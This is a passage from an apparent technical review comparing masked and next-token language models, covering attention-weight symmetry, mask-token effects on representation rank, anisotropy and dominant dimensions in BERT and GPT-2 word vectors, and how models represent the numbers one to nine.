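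The argument may still hold over many passes, since training sometimes hides "12" and sometimes "eggs". The two halves would then match only as closely as the vector at a hidden position resembles the missing word. This resemblance should be greater in the upper layers, where Voita and colleagues found that masked models reconstruct tokens. In masked models that Saponati and colleagues trained, the later layers were more symmetric than the early ones, although this doesn't establish the reason.

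### Why left-to-right training might favour columns

For next-token models, Saponati and colleagues also predict that W will develop a few unusually large columns. If column k is large, entry k of a token's vector strongly influences how much attention the token receives from other positions. Their term "direction" refers to this asymmetry, in which some features matter much more in the token that supplies context than in the token that draws on it.

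The argument depends on how often a token serves as context and how often it is predicted from context. In a text of N tokens, the token at position k can serve as context for N − k later tokens and has k − 1 earlier tokens as context. Token types that tend to come early therefore serve as context more often. This imbalance, together with the assumption that vectors vary more along some dimensions than others, is supposed to make columns grow faster than rows. If every token were equally likely at every position, the effect would disappear.

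This proof is less convincing than the one for symmetry. It concludes that very large columns are more common than very large rows, but near the end it states that row lengths vary more than column lengths, which by the paper's own lemma would make very large rows more common. That could be a notation error. But the squared row lengths and the squared column lengths always have the same sum, so if many rows are shorter than the columns, some other rows must be longer. The evidence for large columns therefore comes mainly from the measurements.

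Models trained on reversed text would be a good test of this account. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that a causal mask doesn't by itself give the training objective a direction, and cites work in which models trained on fully reversed text learned about as well as ordinary ones. Reversal swaps early and late positions, so if the account is right, those models should have large rows instead of large columns.

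### Scores in released models

The directionality score compares the total length of unusually long rows, r, with that of unusually long columns, c:

d = (r − c) / (r + c)

A negative score means long columns dominate. The table gives the median score across layers for some of the language models Saponati and colleagues examined.

| Model | Objective | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
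| BERT (base) | Masked | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa (base) | Masked | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ALBERT (base) | Masked | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| BERT-tiny | Masked | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| ModernBERT (base) | Masked | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | Next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | Next token | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| Llama 2 13B | Next token | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Most masked models score between 0.4 and 0.8 on symmetry, and no next-token model scores above 0.19. ModernBERT is the exception at 0.18, level with the GPT-2 family. Directionality separates the two groups much less clearly. BERT-tiny has the most extreme score of any language model tested, and Llama 2 13B is close to RoBERTa. The paper's results list Llama 3 8B twice, at −0.65 and 0.01.

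Architecture probably affects these scores too, since they vary among models trained with the same objective. Within the Llama 2 family, symmetry is 0.12 for the 7B model and 0.17 for the 13B model, but 0.02 for the 70B model. The 70B model shares each set of key weights among several heads, as do Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, which also score close to zero.

The scores also apply to a sum over all the heads in a layer, although each head computes its attention separately. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, examined 9,512 heads one at a time in fourteen language models, including GPT-2. In every head, similarity between two tokens raises their attention score along half of the directions the symmetric part uses and lowers it along the other half, so the symmetric part isn't simply a measure of similarity. This follows from how attention heads are built, whatever the training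 objective.

### The loss or the direction of attention?

Saponati and colleagues trained the 12-layer BERT architecture from scratch in two versions, one on masked tokens and one on next tokens, using the same text and 200,000 update steps for each. Both versions started with symmetry and directionality scores near zero. The masked version became more symmetric and the next-token version more directional, whether the training text was Wikipedia, general web text or a set of online comments. This rules out training data, tokenizer and model size as the explanation. However, the two versions differed in both the loss and the direction of attention, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

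T5 and similar models come closer to separating the effect of the loss from the effect of attention direction. A single loss trains both the encoder, which processes the input, and the decoder, which generates the output. The encoders' attention weights were much more symmetric than the decoders', but their directionality did not differ significantly. Since the loss is shared, the difference in symmetry probably comes from the direction of attention, although the encoder and decoder also do different jobs. This agrees with the algebra, in which the updates depend on which positions may serve as context. A model that filled in hidden tokens under causal attention would also get one-sided updates.

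How much the models need these patterns is a separate question. In *Symmetric Dot-Product Attention for Efficient Training of BERT Language Models*, Courtois, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) built a symmetric form of attention into BERT-like models. These models scored 79.36 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 78.74 for ordinary attention, and needed half as many training steps.

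*Attention Geometry* (2026) compares three next-token decoders of about 200 million parameters. The unrestricted model reached 0.8471 bits per byte on unseen text (lower is better). A model whose attention scores combined a symmetric part with a directed part reached 0.8492, and one without a freely learned directed part reached 0.8621. These are single runs, but they suggest that leaving out the freely learned directed part raises a next-token model's bits per byte by less than 2%. The causal mask makes attention run one way even when the attention scores are symmetric.

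### Starting from a symmetric matrix

If masked training pushes W towards symmetry, starting with a symmetric W might shorten training. Saponati and colleagues tested this by starting masked models with identical query and key weights, which training could then change freely. "Training saved" is the share of the training run left when the model that started symmetric reached the ordinary model's final loss.

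| Layers and training text | Final loss, ordinary start | Final loss, symmetric start | Training saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, online comments | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4, Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4, web text | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12, online comments | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12, Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12, web text | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The gains are much smaller with 12 layers, and they disappear on the online comments. The matrices that started out symmetric lost some symmetry during training but ended up more symmetric than those with ordinary initialization.

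It isn't clear that symmetry itself helped. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) points out that when queries and keys share one matrix, no token can have a negative score for itself. With random starting weights, the product W_q W_qᵀ is also, on average, a multiple of the identity matrix, so tokens with similar vectors attend to each other from the start. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (Trockman and Kolter, 2023) found that starting close to the identity sped up training and raised accuracy by over 4% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

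Saponati and colleagues treat Trockman and Kolter's result as a special case of their own, since the identity matrix is symmetric. Their result could equally be a version of Trockman and Kolter's, with the benefit coming from attending to similar tokens. Testing a symmetric initialization that doesn't favor similar tokens would help decide between these interpretations, as would testing the same initialization in a next-token model.

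These results don't show that masked and next-token models encode different concepts. W controls how tokens exchange information, and both symmetric and asymmetric matrices can pass the number in "12 eggs" on to the noun. The directionality score also depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the whole vector space changes the lengths of W's columns but doesn't change the cosine between any two vectors or what a linear probe could recover.

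### Dimensions that serve the mask symbol

Meng and colleagues argue that masked training sets aside some of the vectors' dimensions for the mask symbol, which leaves fewer for real words. Their argument uses rank, the number of independent directions that a set of vectors spans. If all the vectors in a three-dimensional space lie on one flat sheet, their rank is two, and the third dimension goes unused.

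1. At the input, every masked position holds the same mask vector and differs from the others only in its position vector. Position vectors span few directions, so the rank is low.
2. At the output, the vectors at masked positions have to produce a suitable set of word probabilities for every context. Language is varied enough that this takes many independent directions, so the rank must be high.
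3. Suppose that in every layer, the vectors at masked positions stayed within the directions that real tokens span. Self-attention replaces vectors with mixtures of one another, which makes them more alike. If R is what remains of the differences between real tokens after layer l, then ‖Rₗ‖ ≤ 4ε‖Rₗ₋₁‖³, where ε depends on the weights. Once R is small enough, it shrinks rapidly towards zero, and all the vectors collapse onto a single direction.
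4. That contradicts the high rank in step 2. In at least one layer, then, the masked positions must use directions that real tokens do not.

The proof covers only self-attention. A real Transformer layer also adds its output to the existing vectors, which works against the collapse in step 3, so the proof doesn't establish that BERT has the problem. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this omission and say the problem still occurs in practice, which makes their measurements more important evidence than the proof.

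They took RoBERTa-base, which has the same number of layers and dimensions as BERT-base, and ran 5 million tokens of text through it twice, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once intact. At each layer they computed an effective rank, the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) ≥ 0.9

Here σᵢ² is proportional to the variation along the i-th main direction, and d is 768. The effective rank was lower for the intact text in almost every layer, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. The effective rank of the masked positions alone rose from layer to layer, which is consistent with steps 1 and 2. A similar gap appeared with BERT's 80/10/10 rule. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) found that this rule did worse on most tasks than using mask symbols alone.

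Some gap is unsurprising, because adding any distinctive group of vectors to a collection tends to increase its spread. The measurement shows that mask vectors vary along directions that real tokens use little, but with a 90% threshold it can't show that real tokens never use those directions. It also compares one model only with itself, so it doesn't show that a masked model's space is narrower than a next-token model's, and the entropy curves from Skean and colleagues don't suggest that it is.

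### Keeping mask symbols out of the encoder

Meng and colleagues ran a better test by removing the supposed cause. They trained a model called MAE-LM, whose encoder receives only the visible tokens, each with its original position. A second network, with four layers, takes the encoder's output, inserts mask symbols at the missing positions and predicts the hidden tokens. They discarded this second network after training. The gap in effective rank closed, and real tokens kept their higher effective rank when the researchers trained the model further on MNLI.

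MAE-LM raised the average GLUE score to 86.1, from 85.2 for a RoBERTa that the same team trained on the same 16 GB of text. On SQuAD 2.0, where a model has to find an answer in a passage or recognise that there is none, exact matches rose from 78.3% to 81.1%. MAE-LM reached RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI in about 40% of the training time. However, the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 64.3 to 63.1. Among larger models, MAE-LM averaged 89.3 on GLUE, compared with 88.9 for the published RoBERTa, which had trained on twice as much data.

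Several variants help to locate the source of the gain.

| What the encoder receives at hidden positions | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Mask symbols (standard training) | 85.2 |
| Mask symbols, with the second network added | 85.1 |
| Mask symbols, reset to the plain mask vector before the second network | 85.9 |
| Random real tokens | 85.1 |
| Nothing (MAE-LM) | 86.1 |

The second network alone makes no difference. Resetting the mask vectors recovers most of the gain, even though the encoder still processes mask symbols. This fits the rank argument well, because with the reset the encoder no longer has to build a prediction at the mask positions, so the vectors there don't need a high rank.

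The random-token result fits this explanation less easily, because replacing every mask symbol with a random token doesn't improve the score. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the random words spoiling the context. If so, the quality of the context matters about as much as the dimensions saved. *ExLM* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that masked text often has several possible meanings and that this ambiguity is a key factor in how well masked models do on later tasks.

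MAE-LM separates the loss from the direction of attention better than the work on symmetry does, because RoBERTa and MAE-LM both predict hidden tokens and use bidirectional attention. They differ in whether the encoder has to represent the mask symbol, so the effect comes from one detail of how masked training is usually done. GPT-2 has no mask symbol, but Meng and colleagues suggest that next-token models could waste dimensions in a similar way on real tokens that are common in training and rare in use. They leave that for future work.

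Effective rank measures how many directions the vectors use, not what those directions encode. The benchmark gains came after further training of the whole network, so we can't tell from them whether any particular concept was missing beforehand. A shortage of dimensions is unlikely to matter much for small sets of numbers, because the vectors for one to nine span at most nine of the 768 dimensions. It could matter more for measures of overall spread such as anisotropy, where BERT's result on ordinary text may partly reflect the directions its training gave the mask token.

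## Word vectors in BERT and GPT-2

An early comparison by Ethayarajh (2019) suggested that GPT-2's word vectors are close together and reflect word meaning poorly, while BERT's are more spread out and reflect it better. Later researchers traced much of this difference to a few vector entries and to the first token of each text.

### Three measures of context

Ethayarajh studied how much a word's vector changes from one sentence to another. He took sentences from a set of similarity tests in which the same words recur, and kept the words that appeared in at least five different contexts. He ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, which is an earlier model built from recurrent networks, and computed three measures at every layer.

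Self-similarity is the average cosine between a word's vectors h₁, …, hₙ in n different sentences. It is 1 if context never changes the vector's direction:

SelfSim(w) = average of cos(hⱼ, hₖ) over all pairs with j ≠ k

Intra-sentence similarity compares each word in a sentence with the average vector of that sentence:

IntraSim(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(s̄, hᵢ), where s̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

Maximum explainable variance is the share of a word's vectors that lies along a single best direction. With the word's vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix that has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, starting from the largest, it is

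MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

Ethayarajh meant this as an upper limit on how well a static embedding, which gives a word the same vector in every context, could replace the model's own vectors.

All three measures rise when all the vectors in a layer share a component. Suppose each of ten vectors is the sum of a part of length 3, which every vector in the layer shares, and a private part of length 1. The private parts are at right angles to the shared part and to each other, so the ten vectors have only the shared part in common. The table gives the scores for these vectors and for their private parts alone.

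| Measure | With the shared part | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Intra-sentence similarity | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Maximum explainable variance | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Ethayarajh therefore subtracted his anisotropy baseline from the two similarities. For maximum explainable variance, the baseline is that measure computed on random words. In the example, subtracting about 0.90 from each score leaves 0.00, 0.05 and 0.01.

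The correction works less well for intra-sentence similarity, because the sentence average includes the word being compared with it. If random words have an average cosine of c, then n words that are no more alike than random ones score √(c + (1 − c)/n). With ten words and c = 0.3, the score is 0.61, or 0.31 after subtracting the baseline. So a positive corrected score doesn't by itself show that the words in a sentence are related.

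### The 2019 results

In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT's vectors were also anisotropic, generally more so in higher layers, although its second-last layer was more anisotropic than its last. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone.

Corrected self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was lowest in GPT-2, where it was almost zero in the last layer. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the vectors that changed most across contexts, though these words have few distinct senses. Ethayarajh concluded that how much a word's vectors vary depends more on the range of contexts it appears in than on its number of meanings.

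The vectors for words in the same sentence became less alike in BERT's upper layers but stayed more alike than those for random words, with corrected scores above 0.20 in all but one layer. In GPT-2, the corrected score was close to zero in most layers and highest in the input layer, where the vectors contain no context.

Both results are hard to interpret. A score of 0.20 or 0.30 in BERT is about what unrelated words in a short sentence would produce. GPT-2's scores are lower than expected, since ten unrelated words with an average cosine of 0.6 would score 0.20 after correction. One possible reason is that long vectors dominate the sentence average. If GPT-2's first-token vectors are even roughly as long as those Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in next-token Transformers, the sentence average is nearly identical to the first token's vector, and the score mostly measures how closely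 the other words' vectors align with that vector.

After correction, the average maximum explainable variance was below 5% in every layer of every model, which Ethayarajh took to mean that static embeddings would be poor replacements for contextual ones. Before correction, it was also below 5% in BERT but about 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. The uncorrected figures don't fit the printed formula, which can't give less than the average cosine for vectors of equal length. With cosines of 0.6 or more, GPT-2 should have scored at least 60%.

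The calculation may have subtracted each word's average vector first. If so, a low score reveals little about how well a static embedding could do, because a static embedding would reproduce that average. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) still cites the 5% figure for BERT to motivate research on extracting word vectors from contextual models.

### Static vectors and word meaning

Ethayarajh also tested the vectors against human judgments. He made one static vector per word by taking the first principal component of its vectors in a given layer, then tested these static vectors on nine standard benchmarks. SimLex999 and WS353 contain word pairs that people have rated for similarity or relatedness, and a model does well if the cosines between its vectors agree with the ratings. For comparison, he included GloVe and FastText, older methods that learn a single vector per word directly.

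| Source of the static vectors | SimLex999 | WS353 | Rare words | MSR analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.194 | 0.339 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| FastText | 0.239 | 0.432 | 0.176 | 0.289 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.315 | 0.394 | 0.208 | 0.389 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.320 | 0.383 | 0.188 | 0.385 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.233 | 0.325 | 0.144 | 0.307 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.140 | 0.113 | 0.163 | 0.021 |

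GPT-2 is far behind BERT on three of these four tests. On the fourth, rare words, it is close to BERT, and its last layer does better than BERT's. Ethayarajh's explanation for the gap was that GPT-2's vectors depend more on context, so a single component summarises them less well. If so, the gap need not mean that next-token prediction teaches a model less about what words mean.

The choice of component could also be responsible. Ethayarajh defines the first component using the raw vectors, without subtracting their average. When all vectors share a strong direction, the component mostly follows that direction, so the static vectors of different words end up nearly parallel.

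This can change which words look most similar. For example, if two unrelated words have static vectors with a shared part of length 4 and orthogonal private parts of length 1, their cosine is 0.94. If two related words have private parts of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, but a shared part of length only 2.5, their cosine is 0.93, so the unrelated pair looks more similar.

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, made static vectors by combining a word's vectors from many sentences, for instance by averaging them. They found that using many contexts significantly improved the results across five models. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) reports that the simpler method of giving the model a word on its own does "dismally" on the same kind of test, and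 that the benefit of averaging levels off quickly as the amount of text grows.

Averaging vectors across sentences removes much of what is specific to each sentence but keeps any direction that all the vectors share. GPT-2's averaged vectors therefore still need a correction before their cosines are comparable with BERT's.

### A few entries dominate the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for the source of the shared direction. A cosine is a sum in which each vector entry contributes one term, uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|). They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Between one and three of the 768 entries supplied most of the average cosine, whereas many would contribute if the vectors filled a cone that involved the whole space.

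| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest entry | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.485 | 35% | 74% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 6 | 0.382 | 79% | 80% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 6 | 0.679 | 75% | 96% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% |

When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine in each layer, the average did not exceed 0.25 in any layer of any model, and the models looked much more alike. RoBERTa, a masked model, had a higher average cosine than GPT-2 in every layer from 2 to 11, so a high average cosine is not unique to next-token prediction.

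The dominant entries also determine which pairs of tokens look similar. In GPT-2's last layer, cosines computed without the top three entries explain only 23% of the variation in cosines computed with all entries. In BERT's layer 11, cosines computed without just the top entry explain only 5%. Raw cosines are therefore unreliable in both models, and BERT's are worse in some layers.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether these entries matter to the models' predictions by setting each entry to zero in turn and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2's last layer, removing the entries that dominate the cosine changed the predictions very little, so two vectors with a cosine near 1 can differ in the entries that affect the predicted next word. The mismatch between an entry's contribution to the cosine and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT.

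Their correction was to standardise every entry, using its average μ and standard deviation σ over a large sample of text:

z = (x − μ) / σ

They applied this to static vectors averaged over 200 to 500 sentences per word, and compared the cosines with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs from four datasets, including SimLex999. Agreement improved in almost every layer of every model, except the early layers of BERT. The last layers, which had looked poor, now did as well as the middle ones or better. Subtracting the average was not enough in GPT-2's last layer, because the dominant entries also vary widely from token to token.

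This is good evidence against the idea that GPT-2 represents word meaning poorly, because its last layer contained information about word similarity that raw cosine similarity didn't show. But Timkey and van Schijndel mainly compared each model with itself before and after the correction, so their result doesn't establish that GPT-2 represents word meaning as well as BERT does.

They also repeated Ethayarajh's measurements with five entries removed from the vectors. In every layer of GPT-2, occurrences of the same word were then clearly more alike than random words, so the finding that GPT-2's last layer is almost completely context-specific did not hold. Intra-sentence similarity rose with depth in every model, which removes the other contrast between BERT and GPT-2. Word identity can be detectable in every layer and still weaken with depth, as the probes of Li and Subramani suggest.

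### GPT-2's first tokens

Timkey and van Schijndel noticed that the dominant entries often took extreme values for full stops or for the first token in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the vectors for first tokens from different inputs had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, even when the tokens were different words.

Causal attention offers a partial explanation. GPT-2's first token has no text before it, so its vector can't contain any context. BERT's input normally starts with a special symbol, which puts the first real word in second position. Some of the contrast between the models may therefore come from how researchers format the input.

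First tokens could also have damaged GPT-2's static vectors. Suppose nine of a word's ten vectors have length 1 and the tenth, from the start of a sentence, has length 30. The tenth accounts for 99% of the total squared length, and the uncentred first component is nearly identical to it. Any other word that had begun a sentence would get nearly the same static vector. Nobody seems to have checked how much of GPT-2's low score on SimLex999 this explains, but leaving out the first word of every sentence would test it.

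Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026), in *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, returned to BERT and GPT-2 with a more detailed design. They used the English Web Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with the grammatical links between words, and divided its tokens into groups by five properties:

- position in the sentence
- length
- part of speech
- distance from the grammatical head, the word that a token depends on
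- number of dependents

In "The box holds 12 eggs", the head of "12" is "eggs", one word to its right. The verb "holds" has two dependents, "box" and "eggs". For each group of tokens, Domenichelli and colleagues measured isotropy and two kinds of dimensionality across the layers.

The formulas on an earlier poster, Domenichelli (2025), in *Shaping Representation Space*, show how isotropy and linear dimension work. Both start from the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the centred vectors along their D main directions. For isotropy, the variances are first rescaled so that they would all equal 1 if they were the same:

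λ̃ᵢ = λᵢ√D / ‖λ‖

IsoScore = 1 − ‖λ̃ − 1‖ / √(2(D − √D))

The score is 1 when the vectors vary equally in every direction and 0 when they vary in only one. A set of two-dimensional vectors with variances of 100 and 1 in the two directions scores about 0.01. Linear dimension is the smallest number of main directions that together account for 99% of the variance.

Linear dimension overestimates the complexity of a curved arrangement. Points along a spiral vary in at least two directions, although one coordinate is enough to locate each of them. Nonlinear measures estimate this smaller number of dimensions from distances between neighbours. One such measure is TwoNN, which Domenichelli explains in the slides *Investigating Representation Geometry in Neural Language Models*. It divides the distance from a point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, the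 probability that this ratio is below r is 1 − r⁻ᵈ. The median ratio is 2 on a line but 1.07 in ten dimensions, so the ratios in a sample give an estimate of d.

Domenichelli and colleagues found that BERT's vectors are more isotropic than GPT-2's and take up more dimensions. They attributed GPT-2's greater anisotropy to a compact cluster of tokens from the beginnings of sentences.

In both models, the vectors of nouns, verbs and other open-class words spread over more dimensions than those of short function words such as "the". Vectors also spread more widely for longer tokens and for predicates with several dependents, and less widely for modifiers that come before the word they modify. The number in "12 eggs" is such a modifier, so its grammatical role may affect how widely its vectors spread, regardless of what the model has learned about quantity.

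The small cluster of first tokens can explain a low isotropy score for GPT-2 when the score is based on variance, but the high cosines between its other tokens must come mostly from the dominant entries. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of 0.623 between tokens that did not come first. Cosine ignores length, so if one token in twenty begins a sentence, first tokens affect only about one pair in ten. Variance depends on squared distance, so if those first tokens lay 30 times as far from the centre of the other vectors as an ordinary token does, about 98% of the variance would lie along one direction.

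### Clusters and the meaning of isotropy

Cai, Huang and colleagues had already questioned the narrow-cone description in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021). They found that contextual vectors form isolated clusters, and argued that the vectors are isotropic within each cluster. Centring each cluster separately removes the offset that makes the whole collection look anisotropic.

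This result is disputed for GPT-2. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) also centred each cluster, and found that BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic while GPT-2 remained far from it. The paper suggests that its result differs from that of Cai and colleagues because they measured isotropy with cosines. Its own measure compares sums of exponentials in different directions, which makes it very sensitive to vector length. Doubling the length of every vector lowers the score but doesn't change the cosines. This sensitivity probably helps explain why the paper scores GPT-2's last layer at about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ and BERT's at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

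*IsoScore* (2021), which introduced the variance-based score, argued that earlier measures don't capture isotropy. Every contextual model it tested, including BERT, scored below 0.18, and later layers were not significantly less isotropic than early ones. This contradicts the 2019 finding that anisotropy grows with depth.

BERT's higher isotropy doesn't necessarily mean that it represents words better. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) show that strict isotropy is incompatible with clusters, and therefore conflicts with the aims of a linear classifier. For example, if the vectors for animals and for tools form two tight groups, most of the variance lies along the line between them, and the isotropy score is low because the categories are easy to separate.

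### What remains of the difference

BERT and GPT-2 still differ in how many dimensions their vectors use and in how much a few entries affect distances. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the distances between tokens before and after removing the three entries with the highest variance. In layers 8 and 9 of GPT-2, the remaining entries explained less than 1% of the variation in the original distances. In BERT, they explained at least 92% in those layers and at least 43% in every layer. Analyses based on raw distances are therefore riskier for GPT-2, especially if the sample includes first tokens.

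The extreme cosines, at least, don't seem to be a general result of next-token prediction. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on the sentence "Cambridge is a beautiful city." The cosines between the final vectors were above 0.90 in the small and medium models, but the vectors spread out evenly in the large and XL models. The paper's wider measurements showed the same pattern. All four models learned by next-token prediction, so the small one, which researchers usually compare with BERT, is a poor guide to how that objective affects cosines.

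*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) found a difference between newer encoders and decoders that may have more to do with the objective. The study examined two encoders, ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa, and two decoders, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words. For each part of speech, it measured how well a token's neighbours in one layer predict its neighbours in another. Determiners, pronouns and prepositions kept more of their original neighbours than other words did in the encoders, but kept the fewest in the middle layers of the decoders.

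Vallisa and colleagues attribute this to the direction of attention. They argue that an encoder can link "the" to its noun immediately, whereas a decoder can do so only after processing the noun. But under causal attention, the vector for "the" never receives information from a noun to its right. A simpler explanation is that the vector is turning into a prediction of the next word, as Voita and colleagues found in their small next-token model. That would affect function words strongly, because "the" alone gives little information about which noun will follow, so the model has to predict the noun from the words before "the".

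## The number line from one to nine

Researchers can check a model's vectors for the numbers one to nine against a known pattern, because these numbers have an obvious order and psychologists have been measuring how people compare them since the 1960s. Word vectors in general have no agreed correct arrangement, so it is hard to say whether BERT's or GPT-2's is better.

### How people compare numbers

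When people judge which of two numbers is larger, some pairs take them longer than others. Psychologists describe three effects:

- Distance: people answer faster when the numbers are further apart, so 1 and 9 take less time than 1 and 2.
- Size: among pairs the same distance apart, people answer faster when the numbers are smaller, so 1 and 2 take less time than 8 and 9.
- Ratio: the time falls as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one rises.

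The usual explanation is a mental number line, on which the numbers lie in order with the larger ones closer together. If the position of n is log₁₀ n, then 1 and 2 lie 0.301 apart and 8 and 9 lie only 0.051 apart, although each pair differs by one. The distance between any two numbers is

log₁₀ y − log₁₀ x = log₁₀(y / x)

so it depends only on their ratio, and 1 and 2 are as far apart as 4 and 8. A single compressed line can therefore produce all three effects, as long as people find it easier to compare points that are further apart.

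The effects don't prove that people have such a line. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, describe a rival account in which the distance and size effects for written numbers have separate causes. In this account, the size effect occurs because people see small numbers more often and so process them faster. The distance effect occurs because people associate some numbers with "large" more strongly than others, and numbers that are far apart differ more in this association. In comparisons among the numbers 1 to 9, 9 is always the larger number, 8 is the larger 87.5% of the time, and 7 is the larger 75% of the time. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, found that the size effect for written symbols depended mainly on the symbols' frequency, not on the ratio of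 their values. Language models also learn from text in which small numbers are more common, so they could show a human-like pattern without representing quantity.

### Cosines in place of reaction times

In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) looked for the three effects in six models of similar size: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, XLNet, BART and the encoder of T5. They gave each model the numbers one to nine as digits ("3"), lowercase words ("three") and capitalised words ("Three"), and recorded each number's vector at every layer. Their main version of BERT ignores capitals, so it has only two distinct formats.

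These vectors come with no reaction times. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that the more similar two number vectors are, the longer it would take to tell the numbers apart. They measured similarity with the cosine, rescaled the cosines to run from 0 to 1, and fitted a curve for each effect:

- For distance, they averaged the cosines of all pairs the same distance apart and fitted a straight line to the eight averages.
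- For size, they averaged the cosines of all pairs with the same smaller number and fitted a straight line to the eight averages.
- For ratio, they fitted the curve a·e^(−bx) + c, where x is the larger number divided by the smaller.

The score in each case is R², the share of the variation that the fitted line or curve explains.

They also used one-dimensional scaling, which places the nine numbers on a line so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities between their vectors as closely as possible. In its standard form, the method looks for positions p₁, …, p₉ that minimise

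Σ (dᵢⱼ − |pᵢ − pⱼ|)², over all pairs i < j

where dᵢⱼ is one minus the cosine. Shah and colleagues anchored 1 on the left of each line and computed the correlation between the nine positions and log 1, …, log 9.

### BERT and GPT-2 rank in opposite orders

The table gives each model's average over layers and formats.

| Model | Training task | Distance (R²) | Size (R²) | Ratio (R²) | Correlation with log line |
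|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masked tokens | 0.960 | 0.827 | 0.831 | 0.368 |
| RoBERTa | Masked tokens | 0.951 | 0.590 | 0.736 | 0.568 |
| GPT-2 | Next token | 0.932 | 0.540 | 0.709 | 0.636 |
| XLNet | Next token, in shuffled order | 0.944 | 0.567 | 0.797 | 0.621 |
| BART | Restoring corrupted text | 0.959 | 0.689 | 0.838 | 0.690 |
| T5 encoder | Filling in missing stretches | 0.953 | 0.709 | 0.826 | 0.475 |

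All six models show a strong distance effect. BERT has the best score for the size effect and GPT-2 the worst. But GPT-2's number line correlates much better with a logarithmic number line than BERT's, which has the lowest correlation of the six. So which objective seems to produce the more human-like number line depends on the test.

RoBERTa also learns by masked prediction, but its scores are closer to GPT-2's than to BERT's in both columns. It differs from GPT-2 by 0.05 on the size effect and 0.07 on the log line, and from BERT by 0.24 and 0.20. The objective therefore can't explain most of the spread. The tokenizer might explain some of it, since RoBERTa uses the same one as GPT-2. Shah and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that preserves capitals, which scored 0.758 on the size effect and 0.554 on the log line. Switching to this version closes about 70% of BERT's gap with GPT-2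 on the log line.

BERT's lead on the size effect comes entirely from number words, as the next table shows. The table also includes the larger versions of three of the models, which have about three times as many parameters.

| Model | Size, all formats | Size, digits | Log line, all formats | Log line, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 0.827 | 0.851 | 0.368 | 0.423 |
| BERT (large) | 0.674 | 0.712 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
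| RoBERTa (base) | 0.590 | 0.783 | 0.568 | 0.587 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 0.471 | 0.677 | 0.572 | 0.473 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.540 | 0.853 | 0.636 | 0.828 |
| GPT-2 (medium) | 0.592 | 0.950 | 0.711 | 0.888 |

On digits, the smaller BERT and GPT-2 models tie on the size effect. Among the larger models, the two measures still rank BERT and GPT-2 in opposite orders across all formats combined, though the gaps are smaller. On digits alone, the larger GPT-2 scores higher on both measures. Scores can also vary widely with model size within one family, as with BART, whose score for the size effect on digits falls from 0.885 in the base version to 0.380 in the large one.

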